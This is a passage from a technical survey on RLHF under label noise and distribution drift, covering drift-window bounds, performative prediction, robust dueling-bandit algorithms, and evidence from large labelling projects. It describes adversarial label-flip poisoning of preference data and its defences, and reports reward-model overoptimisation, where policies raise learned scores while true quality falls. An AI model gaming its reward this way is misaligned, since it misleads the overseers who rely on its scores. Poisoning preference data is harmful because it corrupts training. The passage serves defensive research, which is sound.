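√(d/m) = m × D, so m = (d/D²)^(1/3) and the excess error is about (dD)^(1/3)

For d = 10, ignoring constants, the clean case gives a window of 1,000 labels and an error of 0.01, while arbitrary noise gives a window of about 4,600 labels and an excess error of 0.046. Reducing that excess error to 0.01 would require drift 100 times slower. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) credits Long with the cube-root bound, and Barve and Long with the proof that it is tight.

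Policies often change in jumps, such as a weekly update, and then the largest single change is a poor guide to the average one. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) extends the balance between estimation error and drift to cases where the drift varies over time, including sudden jumps. Suppose one update changes the distribution by 0.1. Using the older labels then adds up to 0.1 to the error, so for d = 10 they are worth keeping until about 100 clean labels have arrived for the new policy. Under arbitrary noise, estimation error falls more slowly, and the number of new labels needed rises to about 1,000.

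In practice, nobody knows the drift rate. For clean labels, Hanneke and colleagues give a learner that sets its window from the data. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it uses the longest recent stretch on which some rule makes no more than about d mistakes. Flipped labels would make this window too short because they cause mistakes, as drift does. If d is 10 and the flip rate is 0.2, the correct rule contradicts about 10 of the latest 50 labels, so the window would stay near 50 even without drift.

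The guarantee in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) doesn't require clean labels. Without knowing the drift rate, the algorithm chooses a window of the m most recent samples that gives nearly the best trade-off between an estimation error of order 1/√m and the largest change in the distribution within the window. But the bound treats all changes alike, so you can't tell from a short window whether the policy, the preferences or the annotators' error rate has changed.

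### Why bounded noise costs less

Under bounded noise with a maximum flip rate of e, Ma and colleagues prove that a learner can keep the square-root rate. Up to logarithmic factors, the best possible excess error is

√(dD / (1 − 2e))

Only the examples on which two rules disagree help the learner choose between them. Under bounded noise, a rule with excess error x disagrees with the right rule on at most x/(1 − 2e) of the data. At e = 0.2, a rule with an excess error of 0.01 disagrees on at most 1.7% of the data. As the remaining candidates get better, fewer noisy labels affect the choice, and the estimation error falls to about d/((1 − 2e) × m). Under arbitrary noise, two almost equally good rules may disagree on half of the data, so chance affects which one looks better much more.

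| Labels (d = 10, D = 0.00001) | Best window | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1,000 | 0.010 |
| Bounded noise, flip rate up to 0.20 | 1,300 | 0.013 |
| Bounded noise, flip rate up to 0.43 | 2,700 | 0.027 |
| Arbitrary noise | 4,600 | 0.046 |

The advantage of bounded noise disappears as the flip rate e approaches one half. In this example, the two bounds meet at a flip rate of about 0.477. If labelers' real indecision counts as noise, the flip rate on near-ties is even closer to one half, so the rate for a learner whose comparisons include many near-ties should be closer to the cube-root rate.

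### A fast algorithm

To reach the square-root rate, the learner has to find the rule that makes the fewest mistakes in the window, which can take exponential time. Ma and colleagues looked for a polynomial-time algorithm for halfspaces, which classify an input by the sign of a weighted sum of its features. A reward model that scores outputs by a weighted sum of features compares two outputs the same way, using the differences between their features as the input. The algorithm needs a margin γ, so no input can lie closer than γ to the boundary. For preference data, this roughly means that there are no near-ties.

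The algorithm works as follows:

1. It divides the stream into epochs of about D^(−2/3) labels, times a logarithmic factor.
2. During the first half of an epoch, it adjusts the weights after every label. If the maximum flip rate is 0.2, a label that contradicts the current rule moves the weights four times as far as one that agrees. Inputs near the boundary also have a larger effect.
3. During the second half, it counts the mistakes of every rule from the first half and picks the best one for the next epoch.

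Labels that contradict the current rule count four times as much as labels that agree with it. If the rule is right about an input and 20% of its labels are flipped, the agreeing labels contribute 0.8 × 1 and the contradicting ones contribute 0.2 × 4 in the opposite direction, so they cancel on average. If the rule is wrong, most labels contradict it and move the weights towards the right answer.

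Ma and colleagues compare every step with the rule that is correct at the end of the first half of the epoch, and show that this rule was wrong on only a small share of the earlier inputs. They cannot assume that the correct weights move slowly, because two boundaries can be far apart and still disagree on very few inputs.

Up to logarithmic factors, the algorithm's error on recorded labels is at most

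e + D^(1/3) / γ

where e is the maximum flip rate. This can be a weak guarantee when the flip rate varies. Suppose annotators flip 10% of the labels on easy comparisons and 30% on close ones, and each kind makes up half of the data. The best rule has an error of 20% on recorded labels. A rule that guesses on every close comparison has an error of 30%, which the guarantee allows even without drift. Ma and colleagues cite evidence that no efficient algorithm can do better in general. If the flip rate is the same for all inputs, they can replace e with the error of the best rule.

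The drift term is also large. At D = 0.00001 and a margin of 0.1, it is about 0.22 before constants and logarithms. Including the logarithm, the prescribed epoch has about 50,000 labels, and the distribution could change by half in that time. The guarantee is useful only when the drift is much slower.

### Evidence that a fast algorithm cannot do better

Ma and colleagues also give formal evidence that efficient algorithms can't recover the square root, even with a constant flip rate. They construct two kinds of data stream, each with a third of its labels negative. In one, the right label is always positive, so every negative label is a flip. The other is identical until shortly before the end, when the right label turns negative for a slowly growing share of inputs, along a hidden random direction. The flip rate falls slightly at the same time to keep the share of negative labels at a third,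 so counting labels doesn't reveal the change.

A learner with an excess error well below D^(1/3) could tell the two streams apart. Ma and colleagues prove that no low-degree polynomial of the data can reliably distinguish them. These polynomials include averages, correlations and other statistics that combine a few examples at a time, which many known algorithms rely on.

This result is proved for low-degree polynomials, and its extension to all polynomial-time methods is a conjecture. The construction also uses a worst case, with a flip rate of one third and drift that starts at a difficult time for the learner and in an unknown direction. A learner may be able to follow a policy more easily if it drifts in a known direction, such as towards longer answers. The obstacle is computing time, since a learner with unlimited computation would still reach the square-root rate with the same labels.

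### When only the inputs drift

In the window calculation, labels lose value with age. But when only the policy shifts, an old label is still as reliable as before for its own comparison. *Active Learning with a Drifting Distribution* (Yang, 2011) studies this case, where the inputs drift but the labelling rule stays fixed, for a learner that chooses which labels to request.

Such a learner may never stop making mistakes, even if the drift per step is limited. Yang points out that the distribution could keep moving into smaller and smaller regions where the learner is still uncertain, so that the number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of examples. RLHF could come close to this worst case, because training steers the policy towards outputs that the reward model overrates.

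Yang therefore assumes that all the distributions belong to a family that a finite number of reference distributions can approximate to any chosen precision. With clean labels, a disagreement-based learner then makes mistakes on a vanishing share of examples. It also requests a vanishing share of the labels, provided that the disagreement coefficient doesn't grow too fast. If a precision of ε takes about ε^(−k) reference distributions, the number of mistakes in T examples grows roughly as

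T^(k/(k+1))

For k = 1 and a million comparisons, the bound is about 1,000 mistakes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Yang also covers Tsybakov noise. If the share of inputs with a flip rate within t of one half is at most proportional to t, the bound rises to about 10,000 excess mistakes, and the learner would request about 100,000 labels multiplied by the disagreement coefficient.

The guarantee weakens quickly as outputs become more complicated. For distributions with smooth densities in n dimensions, k equals n. At n = 100, the bound for clean labels allows about 870,000 mistakes in a million comparisons, so it provides almost no useful limit for a language model whose answers vary in hundreds of ways.

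If the labelling rule also drifts, the learner must keep requesting labels indefinitely. Hanneke and colleagues restart a disagreement-based learner every √(d/D) examples, or about every 1,000 in the running example. It requests labels for a share of about θ × √(dD), where θ is the disagreement coefficient. For θ = 2, that is roughly 2% of examples. The learner treats stale labels as noise and tolerates a few contradictions before it drops a rule. But the theorem allows only for stale labels, and labels that were wrong when given could make the learner discard the right rule.

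### When the learner causes the drift

These theorems assume independent samples. Hanneke and colleagues also assume that the sequence of correct rules is fixed before any data arrive. RLHF violates both assumptions, because its samples are not independent and its drift responds to the learner's mistakes.

The staleness part of the window calculation still holds, because a limit on D also limits staleness, whatever causes the change. The estimation error would need a bound that holds for dependent data, much like the one from the martingale argument for noise-corrected losses.

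A bigger difficulty is that D depends on how strongly the policy reacts to the reward model, so nobody can fix it in advance. Total variation can also exaggerate drift when answers are long. In the earlier 400-token example, the distance between the two policies is close to its maximum of 1, even if the reward model judges both policies' answers equally well. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* describes an alternative called discrepancy, which counts a change only to the extent that it affects the losses of the rules under consideration.

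Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, drop the assumption that drift comes from outside. In their framework, the deployed model determines the distribution of the next data. Retraining fits a new model to the data that the last one produced, and a model is stable if retraining on its own data returns the same model. They prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

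sensitivity × smoothness / curvature < 1

Sensitivity limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. Smoothness limits how much the gradient of the loss changes with the data, and curvature is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most the ratio of sensitivity times smoothness to curvature. At a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its starting value. If the ratio is 1 or more, or the loss lacks the required smoothness or curvature, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the model's parameter alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

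RLHF may often exceed a ratio of 1, because small changes in score change the policy a great deal when the KL penalty is as weak as in the reweighting experiments. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks even below that ratio, because their loss is not convex in their parameters.

### Noise can hide an unstable loop

Consider a policy that starts with answers of about 100 words, while annotators like 200 words best and their true reward falls off quadratically on either side. The reward model can only learn a fixed reward or penalty per word. Each round fits it to the latest policy's comparisons, and then trains a new policy with a KL penalty towards the starting model. If lengths are normally distributed and reward gaps are small, the new average length is

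100 + f × (200 − latest average length)

where f is the strength of the feedback. It grows with the variation in length and with how steeply the true reward falls off, and it shrinks as the KL penalty gets stronger.

At f = 1.5 and without flips, the successive average lengths are 100, 250, 25 and 363 words, and the swings keep growing. A flip rate of 0.2 shrinks small gaps to 0.6 of their size, which lowers f to 0.9 and stabilises the loop. Retraining eventually settles at an average of 147 words, whereas training directly on the true reward with the same KL penalty would give 160. A noise-corrected loss with the right flip rate removes this bias, but it also restores f to 1.5, so the swings grow again.

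Retraining on all the comparisons so far solves both problems here. The formula then uses the average length over all earlier rounds instead of the latest length. With the noise-corrected loss, enough labels and equal batches, the successive lengths are 100, 250, 138, 156 and 159 words, approaching the ideal of 160. Old labels help because the annotators' taste has not changed. If the ideal had moved to 120 words, the old labels would make it harder for the policy to reach it.

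Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove a much more general result about learning from the whole history. It applies to any no-regret learner, meaning one whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, whatever data arrive. Retraining on all past data has this property if the loss is strongly convex. If the learner picks one of its past models at random for each prediction, the resulting mixture is stable, which means that no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. This holds however strongly or abruptly the data respond to the model.

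The proof is again a martingale argument. It also covers data that depend on all earlier models, which suits a policy that continues training from its predecessor.

The result can be combined with noise correction. If the reward is linear in the model's parameters, the corrected loss is still convex. The corrected loss also equals the clean loss on average, so online gradient descent on it gives a mixture that is approximately stable for clean labels, provided the parameters stay within fixed limits and the flip rate is known. At a flip rate of 0.2, the correction increases the largest possible gradient, and therefore the error bound, by a third.

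This guarantee covers both noisy labels and drift that the learner causes, but it applies to a reward model chosen at random from past ones, not to the latest one. A stable policy also isn't necessarily a good one. Perdomo and colleagues show that a stable model can differ from the model with the lowest loss when each is evaluated on the data it produces.

Reaching stability can take many policy updates. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo reduce the number of models a learner has to deploy to about

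number of parameters × log(1/accuracy)

up to logarithmic factors. For ten parameters and an accuracy of 0.01, this is about 46 deployments before constants, or nearly a year of weekly updates. They also prove that, for high accuracy and the worst kinds of response, no method needs substantially fewer. When the ratio of Perdomo and colleagues is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in this mixture gives a single stable model. Well above 1, finding a single stable model is PPAD-hard, which means that it is as hard as a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm.

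## What can be guaranteed when the wrong labels are not random?

The corrections so far assume that labels flip at random. Errors that follow a pattern, such as deliberate tampering or an annotator's consistent misjudgments, don't cancel out. An alternative theoretical approach assumes a limit on how many labels are wrong, but nothing about which ones. It works well when the policy changes, but is useful only if wrong labels are rare.

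### Dueling bandits, regret and a budget of flips

The formal model is the contextual dueling bandit, which is AURORA's setting except that the learner cannot skip the question. In each round the learner sees a context, such as a prompt, and picks two actions, such as answers, for an annotator to compare. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) assumes that an action's true reward is a weighted sum of d known features, with unknown weights θ. As in the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap determines how likely the better action is to win.

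Regret here counts the shortfall of both outputs in each of T rounds:

regret = Σ (2 × best available reward − r(A) − r(B))

where A and B are the outputs it picked. Showing the best answer next to one that is 2 points worse costs 2. The learner can avoid any cost by showing the best answer twice, but then the label teaches it nothing. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average cost of a comparison falls towards zero.

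After each comparison, an adversary sees the two outputs and the annotator's answer, and may flip the label. It can flip at most C labels in T rounds, where C is the corruption budget. Honest votes for the worse output don't count toward C, because the Bradley-Terry model already gives them some probability. In the proof, the adversary stands for any pattern of up to C wrong labels, including the errors of an annotator who always falls for the same trick.

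### Limiting what one label can do

A flipped label does the most damage where the learner has little other evidence. Di and colleagues' algorithm, RCDB, therefore gives labels less weight in unfamiliar territory. It handles each comparison as follows:

1. It takes the difference φ between the features of the two outputs.
2. It computes the uncertainty u = √(φᵀM⁻¹φ). The matrix M = λI + κ Σ wᵢφᵢφᵢᵀ adds up the weighted evidence from earlier comparisons, where λ is a small constant.
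3. It sets the weight w = min(1, α/u).
4. It refits θ by solving λθ + Σ wᵢ(Pᵢ − oᵢ)φᵢ = 0. Here Pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the first output winning, and oᵢ is 1 if the record says that it won and 0 otherwise. This is logistic regression with weights and a slight pull towards zero.
5. For the next context, it picks the pair with the highest sum of estimated rewards plus a bonus proportional to u.

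The constant κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward gaps into probabilities. For the Bradley-Terry model it is about 0.1 if gaps never exceed 2, and about 0.018 if they can reach 4.

On the scale defined by M, one flip can shift the fit by at most w × u, which is never more than α, so all the flips together can shift it by at most αC. Di and colleagues set α = √d/(C√κ), which makes this bound √(d/κ), about as large as the estimation error the learner would have anyway. The weight depends on the two outputs and the history but not on the label, so the method does not discard labels for being surprising.

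### What each flip costs

Up to logarithmic factors, Di and colleagues bound the regret by

d√T/κ + dC/κ

Comparisons with full weight contribute the d√T/κ term of the regret bound, which would be present even without flipped labels, and those with reduced weight contribute the dC/κ term. An earlier weighted method for numerical rewards had a bound of order dC√T, in which flips multiplied the ordinary regret instead of adding to it.

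The table applies the formula to a million comparisons with ten features and κ = 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithms. The figures are averages per comparison. In this setting, a learner can lose at most 4 on one comparison.

| Flipped labels | Regret from learning | Regret from flips |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 50,000 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 200,000 | 0.1 | 20 |

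Over T = 1,000,000 comparisons, up to √T = 1,000 flipped labels add no more to the bound on total loss than learning does without any flips. With 50,000 flips, the bound exceeds the worst possible loss, so it provides no useful guarantee.

Di and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order, so no algorithm can do much better in general. For the part that depends on C, they consider d answers, one of which is better than the rest. The adversary replaces the label with a coin toss in each of the first C comparisons that include the best answer. Each round compares only two answers, so after dC/4 rounds at least half of the answers have been in fewer than C comparisons. If the best answer is among them, the learner has no evidence that it is the best.

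The lower bound uses a preference curve that is equally steep everywhere near zero. The Bradley-Terry curve is steepest for close comparisons, and a refined version of RCDB uses this to remove the factor 1/κ from the main regret from learning. The factor remains in the regret from flipped labels, because the adversary can flip labels only on lopsided comparisons, where the curve is nearly flat.

Flipped labels add even more regret when the goal is to avoid rare disasters. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, apply similar weights to a learner that maximises its average reward over the worst share q of outcomes. The regret from learning grows by a factor of 1/√q, and the regret from flipped labels grows by 1/q. For the worst tenth of outcomes, these factors are about 3 and 10. In simulations of four kinds of attack, the algorithm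 consistently had lower regret with the weights than without them.

### When nobody knows the number of flips

RCDB needs C to set its weights. If the developer has to guess C, the bound holds with the guess in its place, provided the true C is no higher than the guess. If the true C is higher, the only remaining guarantee is the trivial one that regret grows no faster than T.

Assuming a budget of √T flipped labels leaves the order of the regret unchanged. Di and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by He and colleagues that no algorithm can be nearly optimal on clean labels and also keep regret below order T when much more than √T labels are flipped. Some methods can adapt to an unknown budget, but only against a weaker adversary that commits before seeing the learner's choice. Even *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026), which studies numerical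 rewards, assumes a known budget.

### A constant share of wrong labels

In RLHF, more labels usually mean more mistakes. If a fixed share of labels is wrong, C and the regret bound both grow in proportion to T, so collecting more data doesn't lower the bound on average regret.

Chosen flips can do more damage than random flips at the same rate. Suppose an answer wins 75% of its comparisons. Random flips at a rate of 25% lower its recorded wins to 62.5%, so it still looks better than its rivals, and the learner can correct for the flips if it knows the rate. An adversary that may flip a quarter of all labels can reverse a third of the answer's wins, which lowers its recorded wins to 50%, and no amount of data will then reveal which answer is better.

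Real annotators probably make both random and patterned errors, and the theorem can handle the mix. Suppose labels flip at random at a known rate e, and a further C labels are wrong for other reasons. The learner can replace the Bradley-Terry probability p with the probability of the recorded label, e + (1 − 2e)p, as Xu and colleagues do in FA-DPO. The new curve meets Di and colleagues' conditions, with κ multiplied by 1 − 2e. At e = 0.2, both parts of the bound grow by two thirds, but C has to cover only the errors that random flipping doesn't explain. In the example, 200,000 random flips would raise the average regret from learning from 0.1 to about 0.17, whereas counting them in C would add 20.

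### New kinds of output get the least trust

RCDB's guarantee, like AURORA's, still holds when the policy shifts. But when the policy starts producing a new kind of output, RCDB gives the least weight to the labels for that output, where the reward model most needs the annotators' corrections.

Suppose new answers differ in a feature that was the same in every earlier pair. With the table's settings (λ = 1 and a budget of 100 flips), α is 0.1 and the first label about this feature has a weight of 0.1. The weights rise as evidence accumulates, but it still takes about 460 labels to match the evidence of 100 full-weight labels. With a budget of 1,000 flips, it takes about 4,600 labels.

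RCDB makes up for this with a bonus in its selection rule that favors uncertain pairs. Ordinary RLHF has no such bonus. Its annotators label whatever the policy produces, so adding the weights alone could leave the reward model's mistakes about new outputs uncorrected for longer. The theory also requires the reward to be linear in a fixed list of features. Nobody has such a list for a language model's answers, and Di and colleagues leave neural networks to future work.

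### Errors that fade with time

Assuming the worst about annotators may be too pessimistic, since people often get better at a task. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2024) studies annotators who misjudge the reward gap in round t by at most a constant times t^(ρ−1). The errors can take any form within that limit, and their total over T rounds is at most of order T^ρ. At ρ = 0.75, the limit falls to a tenth of its initial value after 10,000 rounds.

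Surprisingly, fading hardly helps. For d-dimensional actions, they prove that any learner can suffer regret of order

d × max(√T, T^ρ)

even if it knows ρ. This is the same order as in earlier lower bounds for errors with the same total that don't have to fade. Over a million comparisons at ρ = 0.75, T^ρ is about 31,600, while √T is 1,000. Errors add nothing to the order of the regret only if they fade at least as fast as 1/√t. The proof uses pairs of possible tastes so similar that even the smallest, latest errors can hide the difference between them.

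The RoSMID algorithm shows the annotator its current choice next to a slightly altered one and adjusts the choice according to the answer. Its steps are smaller when the expected improvement is slower. If the reward curves downwards strongly enough around a single best action, RoSMID's regret matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. In simulations with five dimensions and 100,000 rounds, regret grew no faster than the theory predicted.

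When ρ is unknown and the errors may not fade, the choice of step size trades efficiency against robustness. With steps proportional to T^(−a), where a is at least 0.5 and below 1, RoSMID's average regret still goes to zero if the total error grows more slowly than T^((1+a)/2). But on some problems without errors, its regret is at least of order T^a. Raising a from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the limit on error growth from T^0.75 to T^0.9. For a million comparisons, it also raises the lower bound on regret in those error-free problems from order 1,000 to order 63,000.

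The optimistic assumption may not suit paid labelling. The CIFAR-10H annotators described earlier got worse late in a session, and new annotators keep replacing experienced ones.

### Labels that arrive late

Labels often arrive after the policy has changed. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026) extends RCDB to this case. Each pair is known as soon as it is shown, so the learner can compute u from all the pairs shown so far, including those still waiting for a label. It fits θ only to the labels that have arrived.

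Oh sets α = √d/(C + D), where D measures the delay, and obtains regret of order

d × (√T + C + D)

when all features are visible before the choice. For random delays, D is the average delay in rounds. If an adversary chooses the delays, D is the square root of their total. The square root makes sense because m labels that are outstanding together must already have waited about m²/2 rounds between them, so a limited total allows few gaps in the data at any one time.

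If the weights used only the labels that had arrived, the analysis would give a term proportional to C × D, because each flipped label has more effect when data are scarce. In Oh's experiments, C was 25 and D was 100, so C + D is 125 and C × D is 2,500. Oh's method had lower regret than RCDB in those simulations, averaged over ten runs.

Oh also warns developers not to let such weights filter out legitimate minority feedback. A lone dissenting vote on a familiar kind of comparison keeps its full weight. People with unusual requests face a greater risk, because every label on the resulting comparisons counts for less.

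### Starting from a biased dataset

Developers rarely start online learning without existing data. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) combines an existing dataset of comparisons with new ones. It describes the annotator with two numbers. The first measures how consistently the annotator follows their own view of what is good, from pure guessing to always picking the output they rate higher. The second measures how close that view is to the true reward.

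Low consistency produces random errors, and a mistaken view produces patterned ones.

PSPL keeps a posterior, a probability distribution over possible rewards given all labels so far, starting with those in the old dataset. In each round it draws two reward functions at random from the posterior and works out the best policy for each, and the annotator compares an output from one policy with an output from the other. A gap in the old dataset leaves the posterior wide rather than concentrated on a wrong reward. The two policies tend to differ where the reward is uncertain, so the new comparisons focus on those cases.

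The guarantee bounds simple regret, the shortfall of the final policy alone. For a dataset of fixed size, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of new comparisons. It also approaches zero as the old dataset grows and the annotator approaches an expert. A large dataset alone is not enough, because unlimited labels from one annotator reveal only that annotator's view. Several annotators with independent misconceptions would help more, and the model extends to them.

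The proof covers only problems with a limited number of states, so it doesn't apply to free text. A practical version approximates random draws from the posterior by refitting the model to random subsets of the labels, keeping each new label with probability 0.75 and each old one with probability 0.6. It did better than earlier methods on two small control problems, and better than one of them at generating images that people prefer. It also needs both numbers describing the annotator, and Agnihotri and colleagues propose a way to estimate them.

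### Budgeted flips in a fixed dataset

A fixed dataset is simpler because flipped labels cannot change which comparisons come next. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies DPO on N comparisons when an attacker may flip any K of the labels. For log-linear policies, flipping a label changes that pair's contribution to the gradient by a fixed amount, proportional to the difference between the two answers' features. The size of this change does not depend on which answer the label favors, so the developer can compute it before training without knowing which labels are wrong.

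Trim-K deletes the K pairs whose labels would have the largest effect if flipped, and a softer version gives them less weight instead. If training stays within a limited region around the starting policy, the learned parameters are within a distance of order K/N of those that clean labels would have produced. This bound is also inversely proportional to the curvature of the loss, so it can be large when the loss is nearly flat.

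The bound does not show that trimming is worthwhile. With plain DPO, K flips can shift the average gradient by at most the sum of the K largest effects, divided by N. The explicit bound for Trim-K is never smaller, because it adds terms for the deleted data and the surviving flips to this same quantity.

The case for trimming therefore rests on experiments. Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences and measured the KL divergence between the trained policy and the one that clean labels produce. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the largest effects, trimming cut the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. But Trim-K deletes exactly those pairs, so no wrong labels were left. Under a more realistic attack, which steered the policy towards a chosen target, the divergence was 0.118 with trimming plus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy,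 and 0.130 with the penalty alone.

With smaller attacks, the harm from losing clean data could outweigh the benefit. The developer also has to guess K, much as RCDB needs a guess for C. Guessing too low invalidates the guarantee, and guessing too high deletes more clean data.

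## What have online RLHF experiments shown about drift and label noise together?

Most of the guarantees so far depend on the flip rate, and several need it to stay the same while the policy changes. Records from large labelling projects show that agreement on labels falls as the policy improves. Much of that fall is probably because the responses being compared are closer in quality, but the published figures don't show whether annotators also make more mistakes. Some experiments add wrong labels and others let the policy change, but none of those described below varies the two independently.

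### Labels from successive rounds

A shortage of data may also help explain why agreement between Anthropic's reward model and its annotators fell from 74% to 67% in the 2022 project. Only about 22,000 of the 118,000 helpfulness comparisons came from online policies, so the reward model had fewer examples of very good answers to learn from. The group of crowdworkers also changed during the project. The researchers thought the crowdworkers' quality probably improved, in which case agreement fell despite better labelling.

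*Llama 2* (2023) describes a longer series, in which annotators labelled about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches while Meta kept replacing the chatbots that wrote the answers with better ones. Annotators also rated how much better each chosen answer was. Over the batches, the share rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply, and the share rated "significantly better" fell. Meta's researchers put this down to the improving chatbots, which often left annotators with two equally good answers.

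The reward model's accuracy depends heavily on these ratings. The table shows how often Meta's helpfulness reward model chose the same answer as the annotator on test comparisons held out from every batch.

| Annotator's rating of the chosen answer | Agreement with the reward model |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% |

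Suppose these ratings make up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of an early batch, and 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of a late one. If agreement within each row stays the same, overall agreement falls from 70% to 62%. This drop is slightly larger than the one Anthropic measured, and it occurs without any annotator becoming less careful.

If annotators were making more mistakes, their agreement with the reward model should also fall on comparisons they rate "significantly better", where they are rarely unsure which answer is better. That fall would not be conclusive, because a reward model that had not yet learned to judge the new answers would also cause it. Meta published the agreement for each rating only for all batches combined, so outsiders cannot check whether it fell.

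Other things also changed from batch to batch. Meta brought in more annotators, and the batches grew from about 5,600 comparisons to 249,000. The average example grew from 547 to 1,008 tokens. Meta also asked annotators to start with simple prompts and move on to more complex ones. Annotators probably make more mistakes on longer and harder conversations, though practice probably prevents some.

Agreement between annotators is more direct evidence, because it doesn't involve a reward model. When Meta evaluated its finished chatbots against others, three annotators judged each pair of answers. Meta measured their agreement with Gwet's AC2, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when everyone agrees. The scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. They were near the bottom when two chatbots won about equally often, as Llama 2 70B and ChatGPT did, and near the top when one chatbot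 was clearly better. Since the procedure was the same throughout, agreement most likely fell because the chatbots were closer in quality.

However, agreement between annotators is weak evidence about mistakes when comparisons are close. The next table shows how often two annotators would give the same label to the same comparison, calculated from the reward gaps and flip rate in the running example.

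| Reward gap | No flips | Flip rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 51% |

Label flips lower annotator agreement by 19 percentage points when the gap is 2 but by only 2 points when it is 0.5. Once the policy has improved, annotators agree about half the time whether or not they make mistakes, so a rise in the flip rate could easily go unnoticed.

### The same comparisons, different annotators

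Giving the same comparisons to different people is one way to isolate the effect of the annotators. In a test described in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained in-house experts and people hired from the general public judged the same 209 pairs of answers. The two groups gave the same judgment on 70% of the pairs and opposite preferences on only 4.5%. On the remaining 25.5%, one group preferred an answer and the other called a tie.

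An AI labeller agreed with the experts 64% of the time and with the public group 44%. These figures count ties, so they aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's, but the 20-point gap suggests that changes in a growing workforce like Meta's could hide a trend caused by the policy or be mistaken for one.

Quality control can also raise agreement a great deal. *HelpSteer2* (2024) used up to five annotators per sample and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For helpfulness ratings, kappa rose from 0.465 in the initial collection to 0.706 after the team improved its procedures, and to 0.791 after it removed about 10% of the samples because annotators' ratings were too far apart.

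Some of this gain comes from selection. The team dropped annotators who often disagreed with others, and for each sample it kept only the three annotators who agreed most. If five people each tossed a coin to choose between two answers, at least three would always agree, so keeping only those three would give perfect agreement on random labels. The effect is weaker for HelpSteer2's five-point ratings, but a team that tightens such rules during a project still can't use agreement to tell whether its annotators have improved.

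More recently, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, the published version of Anthropic's data, are noisy, as are up to nearly 50% in other public datasets. Honest wavering could account for much of this noise, since it alone put about a third of the labels on the worse answer in the simulation by Aouad and colleagues. The HH-RLHF estimate covers the whole dataset, so it can't show whether labels got noisier from round to round.

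### Four rounds with an annotator who makes no mistakes

Researchers can avoid these complications by having a gold reward model label the comparisons. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) did this for four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the latest policy, a 410-million-parameter language model, wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model chose between them. The researchers then trained a much smaller reward model on the labels and trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They repeated most experiments with eight random seeds.

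The experiments were about overoptimisation, where the policy's score keeps rising under the learned reward model while its gold score falls. In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model each round kept a positive gold score even at high KL divergence. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained.

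The researchers compared three ways of using old comparisons, restarting the policy from the original model each time.

| Data for the reward model | Comparisons in round four | Gold score in round four |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 4,000 | Highest, especially at KL divergences of 50 to 200 |
| A sample from every round | 1,000 | Slightly better than the latest round alone |
| Latest round only | 1,000 | Lowest of the three, but far better than round one |

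Keeping all the comparisons worked best, but it also gave the reward model four times as much data. A sample from every round, the same size as the latest round, is a fairer test of old comparisons, and it made little difference. With a perfect annotator, most of the benefit of keeping old comparisons therefore seems to come from having more labels.

Meta's researchers had a similar experience with old answers when training Llama 2's chatbot. They trained one version only on the best answers from the version before it, and it got worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions helped considerably, although the researchers gave no figures.

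Continuing from an old policy was riskier than reusing old comparisons. When each round started from the previous round's policy, the policy did not recover from early overoptimisation, and its mean gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. Starting from a mixture of the previous policy's initial and final parameters gave steady improvement, but the worst runs still did not recover. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable choice. It might also help when labels are noisy, because the new policy doesn't carry over behaviour that the previous one learned from wrong labels.

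Wolf and colleagues did not add any wrong labels, so their results don't show whether keeping all the labels is still best when annotators make mistakes. Random flips should strengthen the case for keeping them. By the usual factor of (1 − 2e)², where e is the flip rate, 1,000 labels with a flip rate of 0.2 carry about as much information as 360 clean ones, and 4,000 carry about as much as 1,440. If the flip rate rose to 0.4 in the fourth round, that round's labels would be equivalent to only 40 clean ones, but all four rounds together would still be equivalent to about 1,120, provided the learner allowed for the different flip rates. Discarding old labels could be better if annotators had shared a misconception and later corrected it, because the learner would otherwise keep learning the misconception from those labels.

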